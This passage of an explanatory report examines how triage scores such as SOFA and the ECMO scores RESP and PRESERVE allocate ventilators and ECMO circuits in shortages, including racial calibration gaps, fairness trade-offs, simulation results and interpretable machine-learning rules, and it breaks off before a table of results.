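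Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients, and the Pittsburgh-style bands wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error. LAPS2, the score that Pittsburgh later gave as its example, ranked patients better than SOFA (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.68) and was better calibrated, but it still predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic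 patients.

Age probably explains part of the gap. The Black patients in Miller and colleagues' study were almost eight years younger on average than the White patients, and SOFA doesn't include age. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), SOFA predicted that 23.6% of Black patients on life support would die, and 20.5% did. For White patients it predicted 22.9%, and 25.9% died. Adding age to the score changed the predictions to 22.7% for Black patients and 24.6% for White patients, which were closer for both groups but still off. Miller and colleagues found that a smaller gap remained after they adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. They suggest that long-term hardship may change how the body responds to critical illness, but they couldn't test this with their data.

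### An accurate score that still puts more Black patients last

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the scores that staff at six Boston-area hospitals gave 498 intensive-care patients in the spring of 2020, in case of a shortage. The Massachusetts system, like Pittsburgh's, combined SOFA with points for serious underlying illness or short life expectancy. It put 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). This difference was only just statistically significant, and the difference between Black and White patients alone was not significant.

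The score ranked Black and White patients about equally well (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78), and Riviello and colleagues found no significant miscalibration in either group. Black patients received lower priority because they arrived sicker. Among them, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. Advocates in Massachusetts had blamed the disparity on the points given for chronic illness, which the state replaced with an estimate of life expectancy. Neither version differed significantly by race on its own, and neither did SOFA, but the combined score did.

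The other pandemic studies have mixed results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* studied 2,320 people in a Connecticut hospital system and found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that Black patients had lower odds of dying than White patients, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, other illnesses, SOFA and several social factors. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, which covers 1,127 patients at two hospitals, found no significant link between race and priority score. Miller and colleagues reply that this study looked only at which group patients were in, not at who survived. The objection is fair, because the Black and White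 patients in Miller and colleagues' own study also had nearly identical scores.

### The argument over New Jersey's directive

In April 2020, New Jersey's attorney general issued a directive protecting hospitals from prosecution if they followed an attached rationing policy, an early version of the Pittsburgh model. In *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*, Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2022) repeat a charge they first made in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* a year earlier, that the policy compounds the unfair disadvantage of many Black patients, mainly through SOFA's kidney points and the points for life expectancy. They argue that poor health among Black Americans is partly the result of worse housing, jobs and medical care, so a rule that puts sicker people last disadvantages them again for the same injustice, even if the score is accurate.

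White and Lo, who wrote the policy, replied in the same journal with *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources* (2022). They shared the aim of fairer triage but said that their critics had described only half of the policy. Besides considering the chance of survival and near-term prognosis, the policy gave priority to frontline essential workers and younger patients. White and Lo had included both priorities to promote equity and expected them to narrow racial gaps. They also objected that Schmidt and colleagues had predicted harm "without evidence".

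The rejoinder compares New Jersey's version with the table in White and Lo's reply. New Jersey's version assigns points only for SOFA and life expectancy. Its next paragraph lists age and essential work as "other scoring considerations" that might earn heightened priority, but assigns them no points. White and Lo's table assigns points for both and leaves out SOFA. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that extra criteria do nothing for Black patients who are neither young nor essential workers. As evidence, they cite studies by Ashana and by Miller that appeared after their original article.

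Schmidt and colleagues have the stronger argument about the text, because a triage officer in New Jersey would have worked from the directive's table. It is harder to say whether the other two criteria would have narrowed the gap. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test. It simulated allocation among 998 Chicago-area COVID-19 patients on ventilators. One of its rules combined SOFA with points for severe chronic illness and used age to break ties. With one ventilator for every two patients, 29% of Black patients survived under that rule, against an average of 34%. Age decided only 15% of the choices, too few to offset the points. The simulation left out priority for essential workers, so White and Lo's claim about that priority remains untested.

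White and Lo published a fairer version of the triage guidance in December 2020, but the Pittsburgh website kept offering the older one until June 2021. Schmidt and Roberts write in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and revised ventilator triage guidance* (2021) that Idaho and Montana activated crisis rules based on the outdated text that autumn. Schmidt and colleagues propose that hospitals register their triage rules, and every revision, with the federal health department.

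### Why ranking alone does not rescue the score

A defender of SOFA could say that triage only requires ranking patients correctly, not estimating each patient's risk accurately. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about risk predictions in general. A patient deciding whether to accept a risky treatment needs an accurate estimate. In a shortage, the number of ventilators sets the cut-off, so the hospital only needs to know which patients rank higher, not by how much.

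The argument holds when the error is the same for everyone, but it fails when the error depends on the patient's group. Suppose the score gives Marcus, who is Black, a 24% risk of death and Peter, who is White, a 22% risk, so Peter goes first. If the score overstates risk by 3 points for Black patients and understates it by 3 for White patients, about the size of the errors in the 2025 study of age and triage, the true risks are 21% for Marcus and 25% for Peter, and Marcus should have gone first. The AUROC within each group wouldn't reveal this, because the score can rank patients correctly within each group and still rank them wrongly across groups.

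Percentages also matter when a policy uses fixed cutoffs, as the 2021 Pittsburgh policy does, because an error of 3 percentage points moves some patients across a cutoff.

Kent and colleagues treat fairness between groups as a central problem, separate from how well a score ranks patients, since rationing by even an accurate forecast can give fewer ventilators to people whose health reflects social disadvantage. They also warn that if doctors treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively, more of those patients die, and the records then seem to confirm the outlook. In Miller and colleagues' hospitals, 94.4% of Black patients received full treatment without limits such as a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 90.3% of White patients. This difference could have made SOFA look too pessimistic about Black patients, but it still looked too pessimistic when Miller and colleagues included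 only patients receiving full treatment.

### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Calibrating a score for each group would not satisfy everyone, because two common ideas of fairness conflict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score sorts patients into two risk bands, and only low-risk patients get priority. In every group, 10% of low-risk patients and 50% of high-risk patients die despite treatment.

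| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 500 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 500 |
| Would die despite treatment | 80 + 100 = 180 | 50 + 250 = 300 |
| Would survive with treatment | 820 | 700 |
| Would survive, but lose priority | 100 (12%) | 250 (36%) |

The score is equally accurate about both groups, and yet a Group B patient who would have survived is three times as likely to lose priority. A more careful choice of cut-off can't fix this in general. Let D be a group's death rate, P the share of low-priority patients who would die, and T the share of all deaths that fall among low-priority patients. The share of survivors who lose priority is then

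D/(1 − D) × (1 − P)/P × T.

For Group A this is 0.18/0.82 × 0.5/0.5 × 100/180, or 12%. Every medical score puts some survivors in the low-priority group, so if P and T are the same in both groups but D is not, the result must differ too.

A hospital could reduce the 36% to 12% by giving priority to about 330 of Group B's 500 high-risk patients. It would then refuse every high-risk patient in Group A, although they have the same chance of survival.

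In Miller and colleagues' data, whether SOFA looks unfair to Black patients depends on the measure. In Pittsburgh's top band, Black patients died less often than White patients, which suggests that the band was too strict for them. But among patients who left hospital alive, similar shares had scores outside the top band, at 29.1% of Black patients and 28.1% of White patients. Raising the cut-off by 2 points for Black patients brings the unadjusted death rates in the top band close together, at 4.0% and 3.8%. It also cuts the share of Black survivors who miss the top band to 13.7%, compared with 28.1% of White survivors.

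If the aim is to save the most lives, calibration is the better standard because it gives patients with the same real chance of survival the same priority. Equal error rates appeal to people who think a group's higher death rate is itself an injustice that triage should not repeat. Better data can show whether SOFA is miscalibrated, but not which standard to use.

### What the remedies cost in lives

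A hospital could cap the kidney points of patients with chronic disease. A cap of 2 would not help Marcus, who has only 2, but a cap of 1 would lower his score to 8 and return him to his old band. Leaving out creatinine would lower his score to 7. Ashana and colleagues showed that omitting it improves calibration between the races, but they did not report how many more or fewer patients would die. Omitting it probably does some harm, because the score then also ignores kidneys that failed this week, and sudden kidney failure is a sign of severe illness. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA in 2021 to reduce the bias that people attributed to creatinine.

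The simulations do estimate how many more patients would die under a lottery. Like the Chicago study, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated several rules, using data from 3,707 ventilated admissions at hospitals around Rochester, New York. Both studies assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone refused one would die.

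| Rule | Lives saved per 1,000 patients compared with a lottery: Rochester | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| New York's SOFA bands | 13 | 18 |
| SOFA and severe chronic illness | 9 (ties by lottery) | 24 (ties by age) |
| Youngest first | 29 | 36 |

In Boston, Riviello and colleagues modelled a shortage that left 140 of 244 ventilated patients without a machine. The priority score led to 76 extra deaths and a lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. When only 30 patients went without, the score led to 8 extra deaths and the lottery to 23, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A lottery therefore leads to more deaths overall, and the relative difference is larger when the shortage is mild, because the score is good at identifying the few patients who are almost certain to die.

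The effect on Black patients of rationing ventilators by SOFA score depends on the hospital. In Chicago, Black patients had a mean SOFA of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for White patients, and the SOFA bands gave ventilators to 44% of Black patients and 54% of White patients. Black patients did better under the lottery, where their survival was about the same as everyone else's. In Rochester, Black patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than White patients, and every rule gave them at least an equal share of ventilators. The results may differ because all the Chicago patients had COVID-19, while two-thirds of those in Rochester did not, and because Chicago used the worst score from the first day in intensive care, while Rochester used scores from the 24 hours before patients went on a ventilator. About 86% of the Rochester patients had a SOFA of 7 or less, so in roughly three out of four pairs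 both patients would fall in the same New York band and draw lots.

Some ethicists think a lottery isn't fair to Black patients either, because giving everyone an equal chance at treatment leaves earlier disadvantages in place. Schmidt and colleagues say an unweighted lottery tends to compound them.

Allocating by age instead of SOFA saved the most lives in both cities. In Chicago, Black patients' survival under the youngest-first rule was about average, and in Rochester they received ventilators more often than White patients because they were younger. But only 2.6% of Chicago patients aged 80 or over survived under youngest first, compared with 24% under the lottery. A hospital that removed racial bias this way would almost completely exclude the very old.

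A disadvantage index adjusts the result without changing the score. Pittsburgh uses the Area Deprivation Index. The Social Vulnerability Index ranks neighbourhoods on 15 measures, including unemployment, disability and the size of the minority population. The US National Academies recommended it as a tie-breaker for COVID-19 vaccines. Neither the Rochester nor the Chicago team tested such an index, but Miller and colleagues' death rates allow a rough estimate of its effect on deaths. About 3.6% of all patients in the top band died, compared with 12.2% in the second, so we would expect one extra death for every 12 beds an index moves from top-band to second-band patients. Using an index only as a tie-breaker would lead to far fewer extra deaths, because the patients it chooses between have similar scores.

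Neighbourhood is also an imprecise stand-in for race. In Boston, patients from the most vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods did not get significantly worse priority scores than other patients, but Black patients did. Correcting scores by neighbourhood could therefore miss some of the patients the score disadvantaged and help others it did not.

A reserve system sets aside some beds in advance. With ten beds, a hospital might keep two for patients from disadvantaged areas and use the score to rank patients within each pool, but not across pools. If two or more such patients would have been in the top ten anyway, the reserve need not cause any extra deaths. Otherwise, the number of extra deaths depends on how far down the list the hospital must go to fill the reserved beds. Fenton, Willing and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and ethnicity in the ICU*, consider this approach for intensive care.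 American authorities have used similar systems for donated organs and school places.

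## Survival scores for ECMO

Crisis rules for ventilators used SOFA, a general measure of organ failure. ECMO has its own scores, which estimate a patient's chance of surviving with the treatment. Rationing also requires knowing how patients would fare without ECMO, so these scores alone are not enough for a centre such as Vanderbilt's, which had far more requests than places. The clinicians who choose ECMO patients rely mostly on judgement.

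### What the scores take in and put out

The two main forms of ECMO are venovenous, which returns blood to a vein and supports only the lungs, and venoarterial, which returns it to an artery and also supports the heart. The RESP (Respiratory ECMO Survival Prediction) and PRESERVE (Predicting Death for Severe ARDS on VV-ECMO) scores are for patients whose lungs have failed. ARDS, or acute respiratory distress syndrome, is a severe inflammation of the lungs. The SAVE (Survival After Veno-Arterial ECMO) score is for patients whose hearts are too weak to supply their organs with enough blood.

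RESP is based on the international registry of the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization (ELSO). *Predicting survival after extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe acute respiratory failure* (2014) covers 2,355 adults who received ECMO for lung failure between 2000 and 2012. RESP's designers used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact known before ECMO was linked to leaving hospital alive, and they included twelve facts in the score. Totals run from −22 to 15, and a higher total means a better outlook, the reverse of SOFA.

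Suppose Laura, 54, has viral pneumonia and has been on a ventilator for four days. The points below follow the table in Klinzing, Wenger and colleagues (2015), *External validation of scores proposed for estimation of survival probability*.

| Item | Laura | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 54 | −2 |
| Time on a ventilator before ECMO | Four days | 1 |
| Cause of lung failure | Viral pneumonia | 3 |
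| Muscle-paralysing drugs before ECMO | Yes | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | 80 mmHg | −1 |
| Peak ventilator pressure | 38 cmH2O | 0 |
| Weak immune system, brain dysfunction, infection outside the lungs, nitric oxide, bicarbonate, cardiac arrest | None of these | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

QxMD's *RESP score for VV ECMO survival* gives survival rates for five risk classes: 92% for 6 points or more, 76% for 3 to 5, 57% for −1 to 2, 33% for −5 to −2 and 18% for −6 or less. Laura's estimate is therefore 57%. At 49 she would have had 4 points and an estimate of 76%, so turning 50 can lower a patient's estimate by 19 percentage points. If asthma had caused her lung failure, she would have had 10 points and an estimate of 92%.

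PRESERVE is based on fewer patients than RESP, 140 from three French ICUs, and estimates survival at six months rather than at hospital discharge. It uses age, body mass index, immune status, days on a ventilator, SOFA, two ventilator pressures, and whether staff had turned the patient face down to improve oxygen levels. A higher total means a lower chance of survival. The original survival rates were 97% for 0–2 points, 79% for 3–4, 54% for 5–6 and 16% for 7 or more. If Laura's SOFA is 11, staff have turned her face down, her pressures are within the limits and she is not obese, she gets 2 points, all for her age. PRESERVE then gives her a 97% chance of being alive in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the 57% chance of leaving hospital alive that RESP gives her.

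SAVE uses similar information for heart failure, including its cause, the patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and damage to other organs. Like RESP, it sorts patients into five classes by their chance of leaving hospital alive.

### Performance on new patients

Klinzing and colleagues tested RESP and PRESERVE on 51 patients treated in Zurich between 2008 and 2013. Both scores ranked the 36 patients on venovenous ECMO fairly well by their chance of survival, but neither predicted who would survive among the 15 on venoarterial ECMO. PRESERVE greatly overestimated survival. In its lowest-risk class, 97% of the French patients had survived, compared with 11 of 17 (65%) in Zurich.

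Results elsewhere varied. *Comparison of mortality prediction models in acute respiratory distress syndrome* tested both scores on 108 German patients, and *Validation of survival prediction models for ECMO* on 535 COVID-19 patients who were candidates for it. Mittermaier, Graw and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-ECMO characteristics, organ dysfunction and exploratory mortality prediction*, tested RESP at a large Berlin centre. These are the AUROCs:

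| Patients | RESP | PRESERVE |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to build the score | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Zurich, 36 on venovenous ECMO | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Germany, 108 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19, 535 candidates | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Berlin, 229 without COVID-19 | 0.73 | not tested |
| Berlin, 147 with COVID-19 | 0.60 | not tested |

RESP performed better than PRESERVE, as expected of a score built on 17 times as many patients. But its two COVID-19 results disagree, and the Berlin researchers had to score some items as zero because their records lacked them. *RESP Score* reproduces an earlier warning from RESP's designers that the score might lose calibration as ECMO care changed.

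*Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO* (Pladet, Barten and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest survey of the field. It covered the literature up to January 2022 and found 58 models for predicting death in ECMO patients. Only 14 had been tested on patients outside the group used to develop them. Forty were each developed at a single hospital, and the smallest was based on 17 patients. By the usual checklist for prediction studies, only one of the 58 had a low risk of bias. Most of the scores whose results could be pooled predicted fewer deaths than occurred.

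Pooled AUROCs for SAVE and RESP were between 0.66 and 0.70. SOFA and two other general intensive-care scores had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 in similar patients, so the scores designed for ECMO ranked patients no better than the general ones. Pladet and colleagues suggest that ECMO patients are too varied for the scores to predict survival well, and that much of what determines survival happens after ECMO starts.

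They also note that the number of models keeps growing because a team that finds an existing score predicts poorly for its own patients often builds a new one instead of correcting the old one. The German team did this, and its new score had an AUROC of 0.82 in its own patients but about 0.70 in patients from elsewhere. The Berlin team has now built a new score too. Its AUROC was 0.76 in the patients used to develop it, and it has not yet been tested in patients from elsewhere.

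### The missing half of the estimate

Even a perfect version of RESP would be a poor guide to who should get the last circuit. Suppose two patients need it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with ECMO | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of survival without ECMO | 60% | 10% |
| Gain from ECMO | 10 points | 40 points |

A score that estimates survival on ECMO ranks A above B. The expected number of survivors is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 if A gets the circuit and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if B does. Over ten such pairs, following the score would mean three fewer expected survivors. To save the most lives, a centre has to compare the gains in the last row, but RESP estimates only survival on ECMO, the first row.

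The second row is missing because all 58 models used patients who had already received ECMO. RESP uses only facts known before ECMO starts, which makes it look like a tool for deciding whether to start, but its data include no patients who went without it. The RESP paper still listed identifying the patients "most likely to benefit from ECMO" as one of its aims. Pladet, Luijken and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, write that many studies in the field wrongly make such claims.

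The selection also distorts the first row. Doctors had turned away the patients they thought hopeless, so Laura's 57% is the survival rate among people with her total whom some centre had chosen to treat. Very few of them were old or had cancer. A 78-year-old who got ECMO in 2010 was probably unusually fit, so such patients' survival is a poor guide to how the next 78-year-old would do.

The scores can reasonably be defended on the ground that ECMO is a last resort. If almost everyone who qualifies would die without it, the gain from treatment is nearly the same as the chance of survival with it, so ranking patients by prognosis also ranks them by benefit. Pladet and Luijken accept that, for this reason, an estimate of survival without treatment is not always informative. The strength of this defence depends on how many eligible patients would survive without ECMO, and on how much that chance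 differs between them.

### When circuits ran out

Whitney Gannon's study at Vanderbilt comes close to an answer. According to KFF Health News, her team began taking every call, even when no bed was free, and judged whether it would have offered the patient ECMO. Vanderbilt Health says the team decided medical eligibility first and assessed capacity separately, which is why the researchers call the study a natural experiment. Of the 35 patients who received ECMO, 24 were treated at Vanderbilt and 11 at another centre in the region.

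Nearly 90% of patients without an ECMO circuit died, compared with 43% of those with one, a difference of 46 percentage points. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows young, healthy adults died from COVID-19* (2022), the senior author, Jonathan Casey, describes this as one life saved for every two patients treated. With so few patients, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between about 28 and 65 points, or one life saved for every 1.5 to 3.6 patients treated. Some of the gain may also come from moving to a specialist centre, which the patients without a circuit did not do.

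Only about six of the 55 untreated patients survived, which is important evidence in defence of the scores. Patients like Patient A, who would survive 60% of the time without ECMO, must have been rare among them. After a screen as strict as Vanderbilt's, patients probably do differ in benefit mainly because of how well they do on the machine.

Without such a screen, prognosis and benefit can again differ. Urner, Barnett and colleagues (2022), in *Venovenous extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in patients with acute covid-19 associated respiratory failure*, used records of 7,345 intensive-care patients in 30 countries to imitate a randomised trial. They made two copies of each patient, one assigned to ventilation alone and one to ECMO if oxygen levels fell far enough. They dropped a copy when the patient's real treatment departed from its assignment, and gave extra weight to similar patients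 who remained. Estimated hospital mortality was 26.0% with ECMO available and 33.2% without. This difference is much smaller than Vanderbilt's because it averages over everyone in the study, most of whom were never sick enough for ECMO.

The benefit depended heavily on how little oxygen was reaching the blood. Urner and colleagues measured this with the ratio used for SOFA's lung points, which is normally above 400. Compared with ventilation alone, starting ECMO below 80 lowered the risk of death by 22%, and starting between 80 and 119 lowered it by 13%. Between 120 and 149, the risk was 5% higher. A patient in that last group may well have a good chance of surviving on ECMO, like patient A. The RESP score would not show that ECMO adds little for this patient, because blood oxygen is not among its 12 items.

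RESP agrees better with the evidence about benefit on age and time on a ventilator. ECMO lowered the risk of death by 29% in patients under 50 and by 16% in those 65 or over, and it helped less after a week on a ventilator than after a day. RESP gives lower scores to older patients and to those ventilated for longer. Using it to rank only patients who are severely short of oxygen would do less harm than using it to rank every referral.

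A score that predicts how much a patient would benefit from ECMO would need records of eligible patients who went without it as well as those who received it. Even with those records, nobody can observe the same person with and without ECMO, and the patients doctors refuse usually differ from those they accept. Experts have not agreed how to check such predictions, according to Pladet and Luijken's paper. Newer machine-learning methods have not solved the problem, since all 25 studies reviewed in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO) Prediction of Mortality* (2026) were on patients who received ECMO.

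### How teams choose

For *Clinician Perspectives on the Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Decision-Making Process*, Soled, Kruser and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 doctors and three ECMO coordinators about how they decide who is a candidate for venovenous ECMO. The 24 clinicians came from nine countries, and 16 were American. Each was interviewed for an hour in late 2024. The researchers concluded that the decisions rest largely on clinical judgement.

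All the clinicians considered age, body mass index and days on a ventilator, but they used them differently. Upper age limits ranged from 60 to 80, and limits on ventilator time from 7 to 14 days. Some clinicians worried that a high body mass index would make the tubes hard to fit, while others treated it as a sign of poor health. One team went past the limits on ventilator time and put an 18-year-old on ECMO after 19 days because nobody wanted to give up on someone that young. Several clinicians asked whether the patient had a home and a family to return to. Their reasons concerned recovery, but the committees that rationed early dialysis also weighed people's social circumstances.

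Who got ECMO depended as much on the centre's process as on the patient. At some centres a group voted, and at one, three of six people in a WhatsApp group had to agree. At others, whoever took the call decided. "It all depends on who answers the phone," one clinician said. Clinicians gave more benefit of the doubt to patients already in their hospital, especially after surgery there, than to patients at other hospitals. One centre had funding for about 20 circuits a year, which affected whom it accepted. Another clinician admitted taking some patients because the unit had been quiet. During surges, one centre lowered its age limit to 50.

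Clinicians who defend judgement can point to facts that the scores leave out. Everyone aged 60 or over loses 3 points on RESP, whether they play golf or live in a nursing home. Another clinician described a patient who developed a new pneumonia after ten days on a ventilator, received ECMO although the usual period for starting it had passed, and went home well. Yet all 24 clinicians interviewed said that selection varied in ways it should not. Soled and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and that people recall memorable cases best, so the interviews show how decisions can go, but not how often they go that way.

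The clinicians suggested remedies including written checklists, group decisions even at night, and a person assigned to argue the opposite case. They also proposed tracking the outcomes of patients the team turns down. If many centres did this, they would collect the records that every existing score lacks.

For *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Dao, Savulescu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 48 ECMO staff, mostly intensive-care doctors, between May and August 2020. Most agreed that doing the most good overall mattered more than giving everyone an equal chance. Nearly all (94%) said that in normal times their unit always or often considered the probability of survival with treatment. For starting ECMO, the median respondent set a minimum survival probability of 25% and an upper age limit of 65.

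Like the scores, a survival threshold does not account for how much ECMO improves a patient's chances. A unit with a 25% threshold would refuse someone who has a 20% chance with ECMO and none without it, but accept patient A, who gains half as much. The respondents' reasons for an age limit were also about prognosis. Most did not agree that age should count because older people have already had more years, which is White and Lo's argument for using age to break ties.

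Teams can use a score as one piece of evidence, rather than relying on judgement alone or a rigid cut-off. *Contraindications to the Initiation of Veno-Venous ECMO for Severe Acute Respiratory Failure* advises against deciding on RESP alone, but accepts it as an additional resource. That seems right, because RESP ranks patients moderately well but doesn't predict who would survive without ECMO.

### How long a run takes

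A ventilator policy can treat each machine as one place, but the length of each run matters more with ECMO because circuits are so scarce. Among the COVID-19 patients in Urner and colleagues' study, the median run lasted 13 days, and a quarter lasted 26 days or more. In Berlin, the median was 26.0 days for COVID-19 and 12.6 days for other causes of lung failure. At the Berlin medians, a circuit in constant use for a year would serve about 14 patients with COVID-19 or 29 with other causes of lung failure.

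How long each patient needs the circuit can change who should go first. ECMO raises Patient B's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, but suppose B needs the circuit for 26 days. Patient C gains only 25 points but needs it for ten days. Over 130 days, one circuit could treat five patients like B and save two lives, or 13 patients like C and save about three. Putting C first makes sense only if patients like C keep coming, as they did at Vanderbilt. If few are coming, B should get the circuit.

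RESP, PRESERVE and SAVE do not estimate how long a patient will be on ECMO. In Dao and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said their unit always or often considered expected duration before the pandemic, and 54% said it did so during the pandemic, so teams were making the estimate themselves.

### Taking a circuit from one patient for another

The decision is harder when every circuit is in use and a better candidate arrives. The Pittsburgh and New York plans allowed staff to withdraw a ventilator from one patient to give it to a better candidate. In Dao and colleagues' survey, 33% of respondents said that in normal times they would consider stopping ECMO for a patient with a low but real chance of survival, and 53% said they would during the pandemic.

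Dao and colleagues favour reallocating ECMO when this is necessary to save more lives, as the ventilator plans did, and add that long runs mean fewer people can be treated. They mention a COVID-19 patient in Britain who stayed on ECMO for 15 weeks, as long as eight typical runs, at his family's wish and against the medical team's advice. Allowing withdrawal also makes it easier to accept patients whose chances are unclear, because the team can stop after a fixed trial. A team that can never withdraw ECMO has reason to accept only the patients most likely to survive.

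Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for stopping is scarcity. ELSO's pandemic guidance suggested that doctors might regard ECMO as futile after about 21 days, but Dao and colleagues reply that longer runs sometimes succeed, and the Berlin figures support them. Survivors of COVID-19 had a median run of 29 days, compared with 23 for those who died, so a strict 21-day limit would have ended support for more than half of the survivors. Dao and colleagues still recommend shorter trials in a pandemic, but on this evidence a fixed limit would do serious harm, and families should know that it exists to free the circuit for other patients.

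As with ventilators, the case against withdrawing ECMO starts with the patient's existing reliance on it. Respondents to the survey gave most weight to that patient's own benefit when deciding whether to stop, though they thought more about other patients when deciding whether to start. If the family objected to stopping, 56% would have continued even during the pandemic. One clinician whom Soled and colleagues interviewed called it virtually impossible to take someone off ECMO in favour of another patient, and was glad that the centre had never had to try.

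Opponents can also point out that nobody can make the comparison reliably. Pladet and colleagues found no model that updates its forecast during an ECMO run. By day 20, the data in the RESP score are nearly three weeks old, so the team has to rely on its own impression of whether the lungs are recovering, and an error would kill a patient whom ECMO was about to save.

Supporters of reallocation can take this into account, because their calculation depends on the gain still to come and the time it will take, not on the days already used. Suppose a patient on day 21 has a 40% chance of survival with another ten days of ECMO and no chance without it. Patient B would gain the same 40 percentage points but need 26 days, so even a team that cares only about the number of lives saved should leave the circuit where it is. If the first patient's chance were 10% and the run would last another month,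 the same team should move the circuit to B. Most real cases lie between these two, and deciding them requires a forecast that no existing score can provide.

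## Triage rules learned from patient data

Hospital records contain far more data than the SOFA and RESP scores use, and the data change by the hour. Some researchers have therefore looked for better ways to allocate beds and ventilators using machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past cases. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goh and colleagues (2021) looked for rules short enough for staff to read and apply by hand. Zhu and colleagues compared sepsis patients with equal SOFA-2 totals and built an index too complex to follow step by step. Both teams tested their rules only on the records of past patients.

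### A decision tree for ventilators

A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. In a hypothetical tree for patients who have spent 48 hours on a ventilator, the first question might be whether the SOFA score is above 11. If it is not, the patient keeps the ventilator. If it is, the next question is whether the score has risen since the last assessment, and the ventilator goes to someone else only if it has. A nurse could apply this tree in a minute, and a family could check it.

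Choosing good questions is harder, because each decision affects the later ones. Grand-Clément and colleagues treated triage as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the patient's condition changes partly by chance and partly through the choice, at each assessment, of whether to continue treatment. The computer starts from the last assessment and works backwards.

Suppose Samuel has been on a ventilator for 48 hours and will die without it. His next assessment is in three days. Other patients are waiting, and giving one of them a ventilator would save an average of 0.03 lives per day of use.

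| Samuel at the next assessment | His chance of survival if he continues | Further days needed | Cost to others | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (40% likely) | 0.70 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Worse (60% likely) | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

At that assessment, the hospital should let him continue if he is better and withdraw the ventilator if he is worse. Keeping him on it until then loses 0.09 lives among the others but brings a 40% chance of gaining 0.55, an expected gain of 0.22. The net gain is 0.13, so he should keep the ventilator today. If the hospital had to commit now to treating him to the end, the net gain would be only 0.01, so nearly all the net gain comes from being able to stop later.

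With no limit on complexity, a calculation like this can give a different answer for every combination of age, illness and laboratory result. That is the best rule in theory, but staff could not learn or explain it. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore limited the search to decision trees, which sort patients through a series of questions. Patients with the same answers get the same decision even if their prospects differ. The researchers accept this because staff working under great stress need rules they can use and trust.

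Grand-Clément and colleagues tested their decision trees on the records of 807 patients at New York City's Montefiore hospital system by simulating a shortage of ventilators during COVID-19. The trees led to significantly fewer extra deaths than New York's 2015 guidelines. The researchers concluded that the state would need to adapt its guidelines to COVID-19 before using them, which fits Han and Koch's warning about a timetable designed for influenza. The comparison favored the trees, since they came from COVID-19 patients at the same hospitals. The death counts also depend on the death rate the simulation assumed for patients whom a rule excluded, because the records can't show what would have happened to someone without a ventilator.

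### Twenty networks and 43 measurements

Zhu and colleagues made the opposite choice, with an index that uses 43 items, including vital signs, blood tests, age, sex and weight. A computer can recalculate it every hour. The index averages the outputs of 20 small neural networks, which are programs that pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations and adjust the settings of those calculations during training until their output matches known outcomes. The networks learned from 23,293 hospital admissions in Boston to predict whether a patient would die in hospital or leave for a hospice. Each network has 1,265 settings, so the index has about 25,000, whereas the original SOFA score fits on an index card.

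To test whether the index adds anything to SOFA-2, Zhu and colleagues used a tied-pair AUROC, which counts only pairs of patients with the same SOFA-2 total in which one died and the other survived. An ordinary AUROC would not show this, because much of it comes from pairs that SOFA-2 already separates. They counted discharge to a hospice as death.

Suppose four patients have a SOFA-2 total of 4, and one of them dies. Pairing that patient with each survivor gives three pairs, and the index rates the patient who died as higher risk in two of them. Three other patients have a total of 9, and two die. That gives two more pairs, and the index ranks both correctly. Its tied-pair AUROC is therefore four out of five, or 0.8. The two patients in each pair have the same SOFA-2 total, so the tied-pair AUROC for SOFA-2 is always 0.5.

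Zhu and colleagues tested the index on other patients in Boston, and on patients at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals. These are the tied-pair AUROCs 24 hours after admission to intensive care:

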